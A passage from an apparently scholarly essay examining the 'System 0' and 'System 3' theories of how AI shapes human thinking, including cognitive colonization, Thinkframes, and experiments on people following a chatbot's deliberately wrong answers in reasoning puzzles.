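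Newspaper editors also decide what readers see, but the authors argue that a newspaper is a visible intermediary and gives all its readers the same stories. They say recent AI is new in its combination of features, since older software usually had a narrow purpose and ran only when someone started it.

Maria's search does not fit the definition perfectly, because System 0 is defined as selecting what is relevant before a person has formed a question, and Maria typed one. A video feed that starts playing when she opens an app fits better. Her search would also fail to meet the definition at the computational level if everyone who typed the same words got the same summary.

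The authors allow for this by treating System 0 as a matter of degree. They say that not all AI is System 0 today, that a complete case would satisfy all three levels, and that some widely used systems already come close. This is realistic, but it makes the theory hard to test, because an AI that lacks a feature can still count as a partial System 0. *Position* (2026), a paper favorable to the idea, describes System 0 as a theoretical proposal that has not yet been directly validated by empirical evidence.

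### What System 0 leaves out

System 0 consists of all the AI systems that interact with a particular person, rather than a single product such as a phone or an app. Maria's would include her search engine, map, video feed and suggested email replies. Her husband would have a different System 0 even if he used the same products.

System 0 also leaves out most of what the software does, because the authors limit a person's System 0 to the information she can interact with, given her time, skills and device. When Maria searches, her System 0 does not include everything Google computes. It would be larger if she read ten pages instead of one summary.

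This limit avoids the absurd conclusion that a company's entire data centre is part of Maria's mind. But it creates a difficulty, because a filter works by leaving things out. The page about numb legs is not in Maria's System 0, since she never had access to it, and neither is the process that ranked it too low, since she can't interact with it. Yet that omission is the best example of what the theory is supposed to explain. The authors could include whatever processes affect what she sees, but that would also include most of the data centre's work on her search.

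### The argument that AI is part of the mind

The filtering could be real and important even if System 0 were entirely outside the mind. To show that it is inside, Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues rely on Heersmink's dimensions of integration and argue roughly as follows:

1. An external aid is part of a person's mind if it works closely enough with her thinking, as measured by dimensions such as trust, reliability and individualization.
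2. AI that a person uses habitually does well on many of these dimensions at once.
3. Doing well on many of them at once is close enough.
4. So AI that a person uses habitually is part of her mind.

Critics of the extended mind reject the opening premise, and even some defenders require more than a close connection. *Commentary on “Extended Cognition and the Search for the Mark of Constitution”* quotes one of them, Michael Wheeler, who writes that "bare causal dependency" on outside factors "is simply not enough". According to Wheeler, the outside thing must make up part of the thinking to count as an extension.

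The second premise is partly right. Information passes both ways between people and AI, many people use AI daily, and some of it adapts to them. AI does worse on transparency, which for Heersmink includes how easily a person can understand the aid. The authors write that transparency grows as AI spreads across devices, but later in the same paper they describe AI as opaque, with criteria that companies keep secret and workings that are hard to understand. Both claims can be true if transparency means ease of use in the first and ease of understanding in the second, but then AI does well only on ease of use.

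The third premise sets the threshold that Heersmink left open, but the authors say they cannot fully justify their approach in the paper. A good human personal assistant would probably meet that threshold too, since she exchanges information with her employer all day, knows his preferences and has his trust. Clark and Chalmers were open to the idea that some of a person's beliefs might be in a secretary. Anyone who finds this hard to accept has the same reason to doubt the conclusion about AI.

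The theory's supporters have also described System 0's location in different ways. *The case for human AI interaction as system 0 thinking*, a summary from Riva's university, Università Cattolica, calls AI tools "real extensions of the human mind". Riva wrote in 2025 that System 0 is novel because of "its location outside the individual mind". He may have meant only that it is outside the brain, because he goes on to say that AI becomes functionally integrated into human thinking. Readers have still understood System 0 as outside the mind. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop where education researchers discussed what kind of cognition System 0 would be, describes it as a layer external to humans.

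### Do people mistake AI's words for their own?

The authors concede that depending on a tool does not make it part of the mind. Drivers who always use navigation apps navigate worse without them, but that is compatible with ordinary tool use. So they add a further sign of integration, which is that people experience the AI's output as their own thought. They say that drivers treat the suggested route as simply the way to go, but the study they cite is about spatial memory and navigation and doesn't show how a route feels to the driver. Their main evidence comes from two papers about writing.

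In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) studied "smart replies", the short ready-made answers that messaging apps offer. They paired 438 online workers and asked each pair to agree on three ways the platform they worked for could handle unfairly rejected work. A randomly chosen half could tap smart replies as well as type. Smart replies made up 14.3% of messages on average, and people who had them sent 10.2% more messages per minute.

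Afterwards the participants guessed how often their partner had used smart replies, and their guesses correlated only weakly with actual use (0.22). Participants who suspected their partner of using smart replies a lot rated that partner as less cooperative. But partners who actually used more of them got better ratings, probably because the suggestions were mostly friendly.

A second experiment with 291 pairs varied the tone of the suggestions. Negative suggestions, such as "I don't get it", made conversations more negative than positive ones did. This difference almost disappeared when the researchers removed the tapped replies from the transcripts, so the suggestions had little effect on what people typed themselves. In the first experiment, however, people typed slightly more positive messages when their partner used more smart replies.

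Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues cite Hohenstein and colleagues' paper for two findings it does not contain: that users had trouble distinguishing the suggested wording from their own, and that users' vocabulary became less varied over time. Hohenstein and colleagues measured speed, emotional tone and how partners rated each other. They did not test whether people confused the AI's phrasing with their own, and the conversations lasted about seven minutes. They left it to future research to examine whether personal style might fade over the years.

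The other paper, *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023), did ask people whose text it was. Its 30 participants each created four postcards from an imaginary visit to New York and posted them on a website. They wrote one alone, edited one that the language model GPT-3 had drafted, chose one from three drafts, and accepted one with no say in it. They then marked on a scale whether each text should belong to them or to the AI.

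Participants leaned towards the AI for all three kinds of AI-written postcard. Yet when they entered the author's name on the website, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI for any of these postcards. Most of the others entered their own names. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect, after the people who write speeches and memoirs for others to sign.

The System 0 paper interprets people's signing of AI-written text as a sign that they absorb it into their thinking without reflecting. The results suggest otherwise, because participants generally recognized that the text was not theirs and signed it anyway. Their reasons were also quite reflective. Some thought of AI as a tool that needs no credit, and one worried that friends would be offended to think the participant "couldn't be bothered" to write.

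A second study makes a hidden confusion even less likely. Draxler and colleagues gave 96 people two ready-made postcards and said that an AI had written one and a person called Sasha the other. This time participants picked the authors from a list that included the AI. Of the 96, 71 credited the AI and 79 credited the human ghostwriter. The share crediting the AI was about three-quarters, up from about a fifth in the earlier study. The two studies differed in other ways too, but the increase suggests that many people will credit an AI when the form lists it as an option.

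The first study also compared a model trained on each participant's own writing with one that the researchers only described as personalized. Real personalization did not increase the sense of ownership. With 15 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect, but ownership should have increased if individual tailoring helps make AI part of the self. The only hint of a blurred boundary was that some participants credited the AI with part of a postcard they had written themselves, rather than claiming the AI's work as their own. Draxler and colleagues suggest that these participants had borrowed phrases from the AI's postcards or answered carelessly.

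Even good evidence that people mistake AI's contributions for their own thoughts would not settle whether AI is part of the mind. Otto knows when he is reading his notebook, yet Clark and Chalmers count the notebook as part of his mind. A man who retells a friend's joke and believes he invented it has not made the friend part of his mind.

### What happens when the AI is gone

Julian Jara-Ettinger, a psychologist and computer scientist at Yale, proposed a different test in Communications of the ACM, asking what would change if something were removed. Without System 2, people would have fundamentally different minds. He thinks the same is true of notebooks and other writing materials, because nobody could have worked out how to build a rocket without them. He is less sure about AI, and asked whether the many people who don't use ChatGPT are "really fundamentally that different".

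His comparison is weaker than it looks, because people who avoid ChatGPT still use search engines, maps and video feeds, which the theory also includes. Riva proposes a more direct test: researchers would let people get used to an AI that filters information for them, then take it away. If their performance dropped or they felt lost, he would count this as evidence of a dependence that normally goes unnoticed.

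Such "breakdown" experiments could usefully show how much people rely on AI and whether they realize it, but not that the AI had been part of anyone's mind. People can rely on something that isn't part of their mind, as a commuter does with her car, and they may likewise find out how much only when it breaks down.

Jara-Ettinger also doubted the warning that people will stop thinking critically. He said that people have raised this worry whenever technology has advanced, and that "it hasn't quite happened". Riva expects some harm, but he thinks AI agents could also take in more information than people have time for, and could even protect them from tricks such as a seller pushing certain results to the top of a list. However, he fears that AI companies will take advertisers' money to favour particular choices without telling users.

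### Cognitive colonization

The concept of cognitive colonization starts from this fear of hidden influence. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues use the term for cases where aims designed by outsiders become part of "the architecture of the self". They compare it to a territory whose practices come to serve a foreign power, perhaps while its inhabitants still see them as their own.

System 0 has four conditions. The authors illustrate it with fitness watches that tell people they are tired or stressed. They call this example speculative, and it can also show how the conditions would work.

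| Condition | Meaning | How a fitness watch might meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Integration, with uptake as one's own | The AI is part of the person's thinking, and she treats the resulting judgments as hers | The wearer no longer asks herself whether she is tired, and feels stressed when the watch reports stress |
| Outside direction | Other people's criteria shape what the AI produces | The company chooses what counts as stress and profits when she checks the app often |
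| Misalignment | She would not endorse the influence if she thought about it | She wants to worry less about her health, but the alerts make her worry more |
| Opacity | She can't see the criteria when she uses the AI | The watch shows her a score but not how the company arrived at it |

An ordinary calculator meets at most part of one condition. It may be closely integrated with an accountant's work, but the accountant decides what to calculate, and the calculator has no aims that could conflict with hers.

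Riva and others believe that the main outside aim today is engagement: companies design AI to keep people using it. In practice this favours whatever is comfortable and familiar. Learning requires some difficulty, so an AI that removes all of it may please people but stop them from developing, which the authors call the comfort-growth paradox. A language learner whose app only shows her sentences she can already read would enjoy it and learn very little.

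They distinguish colonization from deference, in which a person more or less knowingly relies on an authority, and from manipulation, in which someone influences her from outside. In colonization, they write, she cannot refuse an authority or detect manipulation because neither is present. They present colonization as a theoretical construct that researchers have not yet isolated in practice. Some of their evidence concerns biases that people pick up from an AI and keep after the AI is gone. This shows that the influence lasts, but not what caused people to accept it.

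Misalignment is the hardest condition to establish. People's aims are often vague, and they can't say whether they endorse an influence they don't know about, so researchers would have to reveal it and ask. If Maria learned that a restaurant had paid to be at the top of her list and she no longer wanted to go there, the recommendation would be misaligned with her aims. If she didn't mind and went anyway, it would not be colonization, even though the payment had been secret. Either way, the undisclosed payment would be ordinary deception, which one could object to without a theory of where the mind ends.

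Others had already pointed out that aids can work against their users. In 2023, the philosophers Timms and Spurrett wrote about "hostile scaffolding", outside supports that serve someone else's interests. The Brains Blog's *Naming and Framing* discusses an article in which Jelle Bruineberg and Regina Fabry criticize a "harmony bias" in research on the extended mind, the assumption that technology always improves thinking. The "hostile" environments that Evans and Stanovich described, such as supermarkets, raise a similar concern. The concept of colonization adds the claim that the hostile element is inside the mind.

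### How a part of the mind could colonize it

That claim seems inconsistent. A country can't colonize itself, so if AI is part of Maria's mind, it is hard to see how AI could colonize her mind.

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues raise this problem and reply that parts of a mind often work against the person. System 1 produces prejudices that people reject on reflection, yet nobody concludes that System 1 is outside the mind. This answers half of the problem well, since it shows that something can be part of a person and still harm her. But the authors still have to explain why harmful output from System 0 is colonization if harmful intuitions from System 1 are not.

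They answer by distinguishing what is native to a mind from what is integrated into it. System 1 is native because it grew out of the person's biology, experience and upbringing, whereas AI joins a mind that already exists. They compare AI to a naturalized citizen, who has all the rights of citizenship but gained them by a different route. Even for a child who has used AI from her earliest years, it would be integrated rather than native, because only parts of the biological brain are native.

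This answer combines two definitions of "native". One is about history, the other about what a thing is made of, and they give different results:

| Case | Did it grow with the person? | Is it in the brain? | Does it serve someone else's aims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fear of snakes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A prejudice from childhood propaganda | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI that a child has always used | Yes | No | Possibly |
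| Otto's notebook | No | No | No |

If history determines what is native to a mind, the child's AI should be native, which the authors deny. If what matters is being in the brain, the prejudice is native and therefore cannot be colonization. But propaganda that a child absorbs so early that she takes it for her own opinion seems as clear a case as any of foreign aims in a mind. The authors say that the agendas of language and culture can in principle be inspected, which may be true for a historian but is little help to the child.

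The brain-based definition also conflicts with the rest of their theory. They included AI in the mind because location doesn't matter, but here location separates colonization from an ordinary bad intuition. Location might matter for one purpose and not the other, but they would have to explain why. The definition doesn't fit their best evidence either. If an AI's bias stays with a person after the AI is gone, the bias is now in her brain, so by this definition it has become native.

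The last column of the table matches the harm more closely than the other two. The propaganda and an AI that secretly serves advertisers are wrong because someone else's aims direct a person's judgment without her knowledge or consent. Three of the four conditions already cover this. The other condition, that the AI must be part of her mind, causes the paradox and could be replaced by the requirement that she takes its judgments for her own. Experiments could then test the authors' claim.

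### Thinkframes and the shared environment

Francesco Branda describes AI's influence without relying on the claim about individual minds. He calls environments in which AI guides the attention and judgment of many people together Thinkframes, and presents them as an extension of System 0 from one person to a population. Social networks are an example, because their recommendation algorithms, moderation rules and page designs affect what millions of users discuss and how they interpret it.

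Guido Cassinadri, who took up the idea in 2026, argues that Thinkframes influence people's thinking without being part of it, much as a noisy office affects everyone who works there. He and Branda warn that a whole population could come to interpret things in the same few ways, determined partly by companies' interests and algorithmic biases.

In *Where and How AI Shapes our Thinking is the Key Point*, Bianchini (2026) sees an advantage in involving many people, who may notice errors that a single user would miss. But he finds the concept too vague. Psychologists have long studied thinking spread across groups and their equipment, such as the crew and instruments that navigate a ship, so Branda needs to say what AI in particular contributes and at which points it affects people.

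Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues object that people mostly share an environment, while AI treats each person differently. For example, Riva and his colleague stood side by side in Los Angeles looking at different maps. Bergamaschi Ganapini's group thinks a population's habits are only the sum of what AI does to each person separately.

Both sides refer to the same experiment. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, another could ask the language model GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Most of those who could ask for ideas did. Then 600 other people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help. Their ratings of "usefulness" covered things like whether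 a story suited its readers and could become a publishable book.

| Compared with stories written without AI | One idea available | Up to five ideas available |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

The researchers measured similarity with software that turns each story into a list of numbers and compares the lists on a scale from 0 to 100. Scores for the unaided stories ranged over only 8.10 points, so the 0.871-point increase from one AI idea was nearly 11% of that range. The stories also moved closer to the AI's ideas, which suggests that writers stayed near what it gave them.

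The least creative writers benefited most. Doshi and Hauser had first measured the writers' creativity by asking them for ten words as different from each other as possible. Those with low scores wrote stories up to 10.7% more novel when they could get five ideas from the AI. This brought them level with the most creative writers, who gained almost nothing. Each writer therefore had a reason to use the AI, even though the stories as a whole became less varied. A 2026 review, *Creativity beyond the isolated mind*, cautions that such effects depend on people's expertise and how they use the tools.

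Cassinadri's side can describe this as an environment that makes people more alike. The System 0 authors reply that the writers shared no environment, since each used the AI alone and the stories converged only because the same training lay behind every idea. They are right that the writers did not influence one another. But the experiment does not support their account of the mind either, because a common source of ideas was enough to make the stories more alike. Each writer used the AI for only one short story and could get at most five brief ideas from it, so they had no time to form a habit. The AI had no information about them and did not tailor its ideas to them.

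Personalization should, if anything, make people less alike, because each person gets different information. Riva warns that algorithms are breaking up a shared reality into personal ones. System 0 is supposed to make people both more alike and less alike. Both could happen, since two people could read different news in the same bland style, but the theory doesn't yet predict when each effect will occur. Researchers could test this by repeating the story experiment with an added group whose AI had learned each writer's tastes. If those stories turned out as similar as the rest, the AI's common training would matter more than the personalization.

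The two views are also less opposed than they seem in the debate. Cassinadri and Bianchini (2026) accept that some AI can extend a person's mind, and distinguish AI that forms part of someone's thinking from AI that complements or replaces it. The same search engine could then be a shared environment for most of its users and something closer to Otto's notebook for a few.

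## System 3 and the idea of cognitive surrender

System 0 concerns what AI does before people start thinking, but people also ask AI for the answer in the middle of a problem. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, marketing researchers at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, built their Tri-System Theory around these cases. In their theory, System 3 is AI that a person can consult while reasoning. Their main worry is cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts an AI's answer as her own with little or no scrutiny.

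They released the theory as a preprint in January 2026, with three experiments on people who could ask a chatbot for help. No journal version seems to have appeared, but they have explained their ideas further in interviews, not always consistently.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, argue that dual-process theories share a "brain-bound cognition assumption" that all thinking happens inside a person's head. On this assumption, AI can only serve as a tool or trigger a person's own thinking. Dual-process theorists therefore don't explain how people decide, from moment to moment, whether to trust an AI, override it or let it decide for them.

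The criticism fits Kahneman, whose two systems both belong to one person's mind, but it fits Frankish less well, because he counts long division on paper as System 2 reasoning. A theorist can also place intuition and deliberation in the brain without denying that machines solve problems. Still, Shaw and Nave have found a real gap, because Gilbert's model of reminders explains when people hand something over to a device but covers only memory, not judgment.

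### What System 3 is

Shaw and Nave define System 3 by four properties:

- External: it runs outside the nervous system, for example on a company's servers, and people cannot examine it by introspection.
- Automated: algorithms carry out the work, such as recognizing patterns, making predictions and summarizing.
- Data-driven: its output depends on the data behind it, including their gaps and biases.
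- Dynamic: it responds to people and circumstances in real time.

Together these properties exclude most older aids. Otto's notebook is external but does nothing by itself. A calculator is external, automated and responsive to every key, but it was not trained on data. A doctor adapts her advice to the patient but is not automated. A chatbot has all four properties. Shaw said in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026) that System 3 does not refer to any particular product, such as ChatGPT or Claude.

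Unlike the System 0 authors, Shaw and Nave do not need to show that AI is part of anyone's mind, because they place System 3 outside the brain and claim only that it takes part in reasoning. They compare it with the other two systems like this:

| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Human, intuitive | Human, analytical | Artificial, statistical |
| Speed | Fast | Slow | Fast or variable |
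| Effort | Low | High | None or variable |
| Accuracy | Prone to bias | Sound, but takes work | High on structured tasks, unreliable on open-ended ones |
| Emotion | Driven by it | Regulates it | Neutral |
| Ethics | Implicit norms | Explicit deliberation | Nonpartisan, depending on training data |
| Justification | From experience, or made up afterwards | Reasoned and put into words | From data, supplied from outside |

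Nave sees System 3 as a mixture of the other two, since it looks as analytical as System 2 but takes almost as little effort as System 1. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, he said that its mere existence changes how people use intuition and deliberation. But the effort row gives the effort of thinking for Systems 1 and 2, and the effort of getting an answer from something else for System 3. By the System 3 standard, asking a friend who is good at mathematics also takes little effort.

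The claims of neutrality are the weakest part of the comparison. On the Capitol Forum call, the host, Teddy Downey, asked how anyone could know that an AI was neutral and well trained. Nave conceded that no one could, but pointed out that human minds are also biased. Shaw replied that today's products have their own biases and that the theory concerns what the technology could be with the right training, so the table compares real people with a potential future AI.

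### Six routes to an answer

Shaw and Nave describe six routes from a problem to a response. Suppose Dana pays $1,500 a month on her mortgage and has 20 years left. Another bank offers her a lower interest rate and a payment of $1,150 a month, but for 30 years. She wants to pay as little as possible in total.

1,500 × 12 × 20 = $360,000

1,150 × 12 × 30 = $414,000

The new loan would cost her $54,000 more. Its lower monthly payment works like the lure in a CRT problem.

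| Route | Path | What Dana does |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition | System 1 | Sees the lower payment and takes the offer |
| Deliberation | System 1, then doubt, then System 2 | Notices the extra ten years, works out both totals and keeps her old loan |
| Cognitive offloading | System 1 or 2, then System 3, then System 1 or 2 | Decides to compare the totals, has an AI calculate them and makes up her own mind |
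| Cognitive surrender | System 1 briefly, then System 3, sometimes System 1 again | Asks an AI whether to refinance, reads that she will save $350 a month and signs |
| Hybrid routes | Various | Gets the same advice from the AI, works out the totals herself and rejects it |
| Autopilot | System 3 only | Takes no part, because software makes the decision |

The hybrid routes also include checking an AI's advice before adopting it, and adopting it first and finding reasons afterwards. Some routes take much longer. For example, if an AI compared the totals every time Dana asked about a loan, she might eventually distrust low monthly payments without asking the AI.

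The deliberation route is the default-interventionist model. AI complicates it because a person who doubts her intuition can now either think harder or open a chatbot. Shaw and Nave give no rule for which she will choose, but they list conditions that make surrender more likely: time pressure, a difficult task, little knowledge of the subject, high trust in AI and a wish to avoid effort.

Shaw and Nave also suggest that surrender happens because a fluent, confident answer seems authoritative, so people examine it less and feel less doubt. De Neys's model of competing intuitions can illustrate this, although Shaw and Nave do not use it. On her own, Dana might be suspicious enough of the extra ten years to start deliberating. If an AI recommends refinancing, her intuition in favour of the loan grows stronger, her uncertainty falls below the threshold for deliberating, and she signs without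 working anything out.

### Whether autopilot makes sense

Shaw and Nave write that on the autopilot route, the stimulus "never enters the brain side of the brain boundary". It is hard to see how a person could answer a question this way. Dana has to read the AI's advice well enough to know whether it recommends the loan, and then sign. Even someone who copies an AI's answer into a form without thinking about it has to read and type it. That uses a little of System 1, so it counts as surrender rather than autopilot.

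Autopilot is easier to understand when the person does not give the response. Dana might let an app refinance her mortgage whenever it finds a lower monthly payment, even while she is asleep. Her brain is not involved in the refinancing, but she had already decided, intuitively or deliberately, to give the app permission. Or the app might hide some loan offers so that she never considers them. This is the kind of filtering the term System 0 refers to, and Shaw and Nave cite Chiriatti and colleagues when they introduce autopilot.

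So autopilot can describe what software does on a person's behalf, or before she looks, but not how she reaches a judgment. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, participants who wanted the chatbot's help had to consult it and then type in an answer, so autopilot could not have produced those answers.

### What counts as surrender

Shaw and Nave formally define cognitive surrender as a tendency to defer "judgment, effort, and responsibility" to System 3's output, particularly when the output is fluent, confident or easy to get. Elsewhere in the paper, they use the term for a single act of adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. In their description of the surrender route, the person does not verify or deliberate at all. All three describe someone who adopts an AI's answer without properly evaluating it.

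They distinguish surrender from offloading by how much a person hands over and by whether she evaluates what she gets back, two tests that sometimes classify the same case differently. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) relies on the first test, describing a person who offloads as delegating a narrow task, such as arithmetic, while keeping control of how to solve the problem.

| | Dana checks the result | Dana does not check it |
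|---|---|---|
| The AI calculates the two totals | Offloading | Offloading by the first test, surrender by the second |
| The AI decides whether she should refinance | Surrender by the first test, a hybrid route by the second | Surrender |

The most consistent reading of Shaw and Nave is that surrender requires both handing over a whole question and adopting the answer without checking it. A lack of checking is not enough, because they treat using a calculator as offloading even though few people check its arithmetic. Handing over a whole question is not enough either, because they allow for people who verify an AI's answer before adopting it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes surrender similarly, as the AI's output superseding the user's judgment instead of supporting it.

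Shaw and Nave include following Google Maps through unfamiliar streets among their first examples of surrender, but later give navigating by GPS as an example of offloading. On this reading it is offloading, because a driver who has decided where to go and lets an app choose the turns has handed over only part of the problem.

Offloading can also turn into surrender. Shaw told the Capitol Forum that people may come to trust AI by delegating tasks it does well, such as writing code. They may then start relying on it, without noticing the change, for things like mental health, where it could be much less accurate. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a related danger, in which people get beliefs from an AI rather than only having it do tasks such as drafting a reply. Someone who gets a belief about their partner this way may act on it and adopt related beliefs.

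The difference between surrender and automation bias is smaller than Shaw and Nave suggest. They say that automation bias concerns specific errors, while surrender is a broader dependence in which people stop deliberating. But *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) includes reduced independent verification in its description of automation bias, and Mosier and Skitka had already described that bias as a shortcut around thinking. A clearer difference is that automation bias requires the aid to be wrong. Dana surrenders even if the advice she accepts is good. If the advice is bad and she has the figures that would show it, accepting it is also automation bias.

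People also accept advice from human experts without checking it. A patient who accepts a diagnosis without asking any questions is surrendering in the same way as someone who accepts an AI's answer unchecked. When Downey asked Nave and Shaw whether people surrender to other people, they answered that AI is always available, never gets tired and covers every subject. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) adds that human advice usually comes with signs of doubt, which prompt people to evaluate it. These differences could make surrender to AI more common than surrender to people.

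Nave has also described surrender more narrowly, telling Wharton Executive Education that the person adopts the AI's decision "without recognizing the transfer has occurred". The preprint says only that people may not know when or why they have deferred. Nobody could choose to surrender if it had to go unnoticed, but on the April call Nave had spoken of people who want to surrender and take responsibility for doing so. The broader definition fits the experiments better, because they recorded participants' answers but not whether participants realized they had deferred.

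### Borderline cases

Dana might read the AI's advice carefully but accept it only because it sounds calm and professional. This is surrender, because she hasn't looked for anything that shows whether refinancing would save her money. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* proposes that fluent text in correct medical language may appeal to doctors' intuition and make careful checking less likely. Tone can be useful evidence when it reflects how much an adviser knows, as when a bank clerk hesitates over an unusual loan. It didn't help in Shaw and Nave's experiments, where the chatbot gave its wrong answers confidently.

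An expert with good grounds for trusting an AI is harder to classify. Suppose a mortgage adviser has compared an AI's recommendations with her own calculations on several hundred loans and found almost no mistakes. She then accepts the next recommendation without checking it. Shaw and Nave do not specify whether her earlier testing counts as scrutiny. If it doesn't, surrender includes a great deal of sensible reliance on experts and instruments. If it does, researchers can't tell from a single answer whether someone has surrendered, because they also need to know about that person's past experience with the AI.

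Dana could also ask the AI for its reasons, see that it has produced five paragraphs, and accept the advice without reading them. Anyone who looked at the chat would think she had been careful. But reasons she has not read cannot help her find a mistake, so she has surrendered. If she had followed the argument step by step and missed an error, she would have deliberated and got it wrong.

The experiments do not separate these two versions of Dana. When a participant consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave scored following it as surrender, and overriding it and answering correctly as offloading. A participant therefore counts as having surrendered even if she studied the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing, or had already thought of the same wrong answer. Someone who ignored the chatbot's answer and solved the problem alone counts as having offloaded, although she did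 all the work herself and Shaw and Nave list overriding an AI among the hybrid routes. They expect people who surrender to give shorter justifications for their answers. Asking for justifications would help researchers find out who had read and understood the explanation.

### When surrender is rational

Shaw and Nave stress that surrender is "not inherently irrational". They accept that deferring to an AI could be the best policy where it makes statistically better judgments than people, as it may when assessing risks or analysing large amounts of data. On the Capitol Forum call, Nave said that if the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it".

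People usually can't tell whether an AI is right this time, however, or they would not need to ask. They have to go by how often it is right about similar questions, what a mistake would cost and how hard the answer is to check. Suppose an AI wrongly recommends refinancing in one out of ten cases like Dana's. Accepting its recommendation unchecked would then cost her, on average:

0.1 × $54,000 = $5,400

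She could prevent this with two short multiplications, so she should check even though the AI is right 90% of the time. If she were asking an equally reliable AI about restaurants, a mistake would lead to one disappointing dinner, and checking might not be worth the trouble.

Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton that the question now is when surrender is adaptive. To answer it, researchers have to distinguish a loss of independent judgment from an efficient division of labour. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) notes that this distinction is difficult to draw because following AI advice is usually rational. The advice in that study was usually wrong, so participants who followed it were not delegating to a reliable tool. But someone who has found AI reliable elsewhere may have good reason to trust it until they discover the errors.

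## Experiments on following wrong AI answers

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people to measure how often an AI's errors mislead them. Participants worked on seven CRT-type problems, each with a lure, which gave 9,593 trials (one person's attempt at one problem). Most participants could consult an on-screen chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the rest worked without it, which showed how people answer unaided. A hidden instruction told the chatbot to give the right answer to some problems and the lure to others, chosen at random, so the researchers knew which of its answers were wrong. On a problem like the bat and ball, one person might read that the ball costs 5 cents, and another might read an equally confident explanation of why it costs 10.

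In Study 1, 359 people came to a university laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 121 of them to work alone and 238 to work with access to the chatbot.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot gave the right answer | Chatbot gave the lure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems answered correctly | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Problems on which people consulted the chatbot | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| How often they followed it after consulting it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

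The accuracy figures include problems on which people had access to the chatbot but did not consult it. Because the chatbot's wrong answers were assigned at random, the 39.5-point gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice must come from the advice itself.

People with the chatbot also reported higher confidence, averaging 77.0% against 65.3% for people who worked alone. Some of this extra confidence was justified, because their accuracy averaged about 51% across right and wrong advice, 5 points higher than without the chatbot. But their confidence was almost 12 points higher, and those who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

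### How much the wrong advice changed

The follow rate of 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answer was the one that many people choose unaided. Someone who would have answered 10 cents anyway, and who then reads "10 cents" on the screen, counts as having followed the AI. A better measure of the harm is how much accuracy fell compared with people who had no chatbot:

45.8 − 31.5 = 14.3 percentage points

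This assumes that the two groups were similar, as random assignment should ensure, so that people with the chatbot would also have got 45.8% right without it. The figure does not include people who gave the lure but would have made some other mistake without the chatbot, because they would have been wrong either way.

The 14.3 points are an average over all the problems with wrong advice, though people consulted the chatbot on only 52.8% of them. If it had no effect on the rest, the whole loss falls on the problems where they did consult it:

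14.3 / 0.528 ≈ 27 percentage points

Study 2 gives this assumption some support, since people who used the chatbot at most once did about as well as people without it. The assumption could still be wrong. For example, if having a chatbot available made people less careful even when they didn't consult it, the loss from consulting it would be smaller than 27 points.

When people consulted the chatbot and got a lure, they followed it about 80 times out of 100. The two results together show that they would otherwise have been right in about 27 of those 80 cases and wrong anyway in the other 53. So following the lure lowered accuracy in only about a third of the cases where people did it. The 27 is a net figure, so if a suspicious explanation led some people to correct an error of their own, the chatbot must have misled people in more than 27 cases.

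A third calculation shows how reliable the AI has to be before access to it helps. If it is right with probability p, and people behave as they did in Study 1, their average accuracy is:

71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) = 31.5 + 39.5p

This equals the unaided 45.8% when:

p = 14.3 / 39.5 ≈ 0.36

Access to the AI therefore raises average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 36% of the time. A person who copied every answer would benefit only if the AI was right more than 45.8% of the time. The participants' threshold is lower because they rejected wrong advice more often than right advice.

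With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the same formula gives an average accuracy of 67%. That is 21 points better than working alone but 23 points worse than copying the AI every time, mainly because people answered almost half of the problems without consulting it. On this set of problems, ignoring a good AI would lower accuracy more than trusting it too much.

The calculation assumes that people would consult and follow a more reliable AI as often as they did this one, which was right only about half the time. They would probably change their habits as they learned how reliable it was. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious, which is reasonable for puzzles but not for medical or financial advice.

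### Time pressure, pay and feedback

Study 2 tested whether people rely on AI more when they are short of time. All 485 participants could use the chatbot on every problem except one, randomly placed, which measured their unaided accuracy. About half had a limit of 30 seconds per problem. The limit cut accuracy on the unaided problem from 46.9% to 32.6%, but it did not make participants consult the chatbot more often (49.9% of problems with the limit, 53.9% without). They also followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3% with the limit, 74.6% without).

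How well people did under the time limit depended on whether the chatbot was right. Among people who consulted it at least twice, those with the limit got 71.3% right when it was accurate, but only 12.1% when it gave the lure. Without the limit, the figures were 80.0% and 20.4%. These people had chosen to use the chatbot, so they may differ in other ways from those who did not.

Study 3 had 450 online participants. About half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately after each problem whether they had solved it.

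| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
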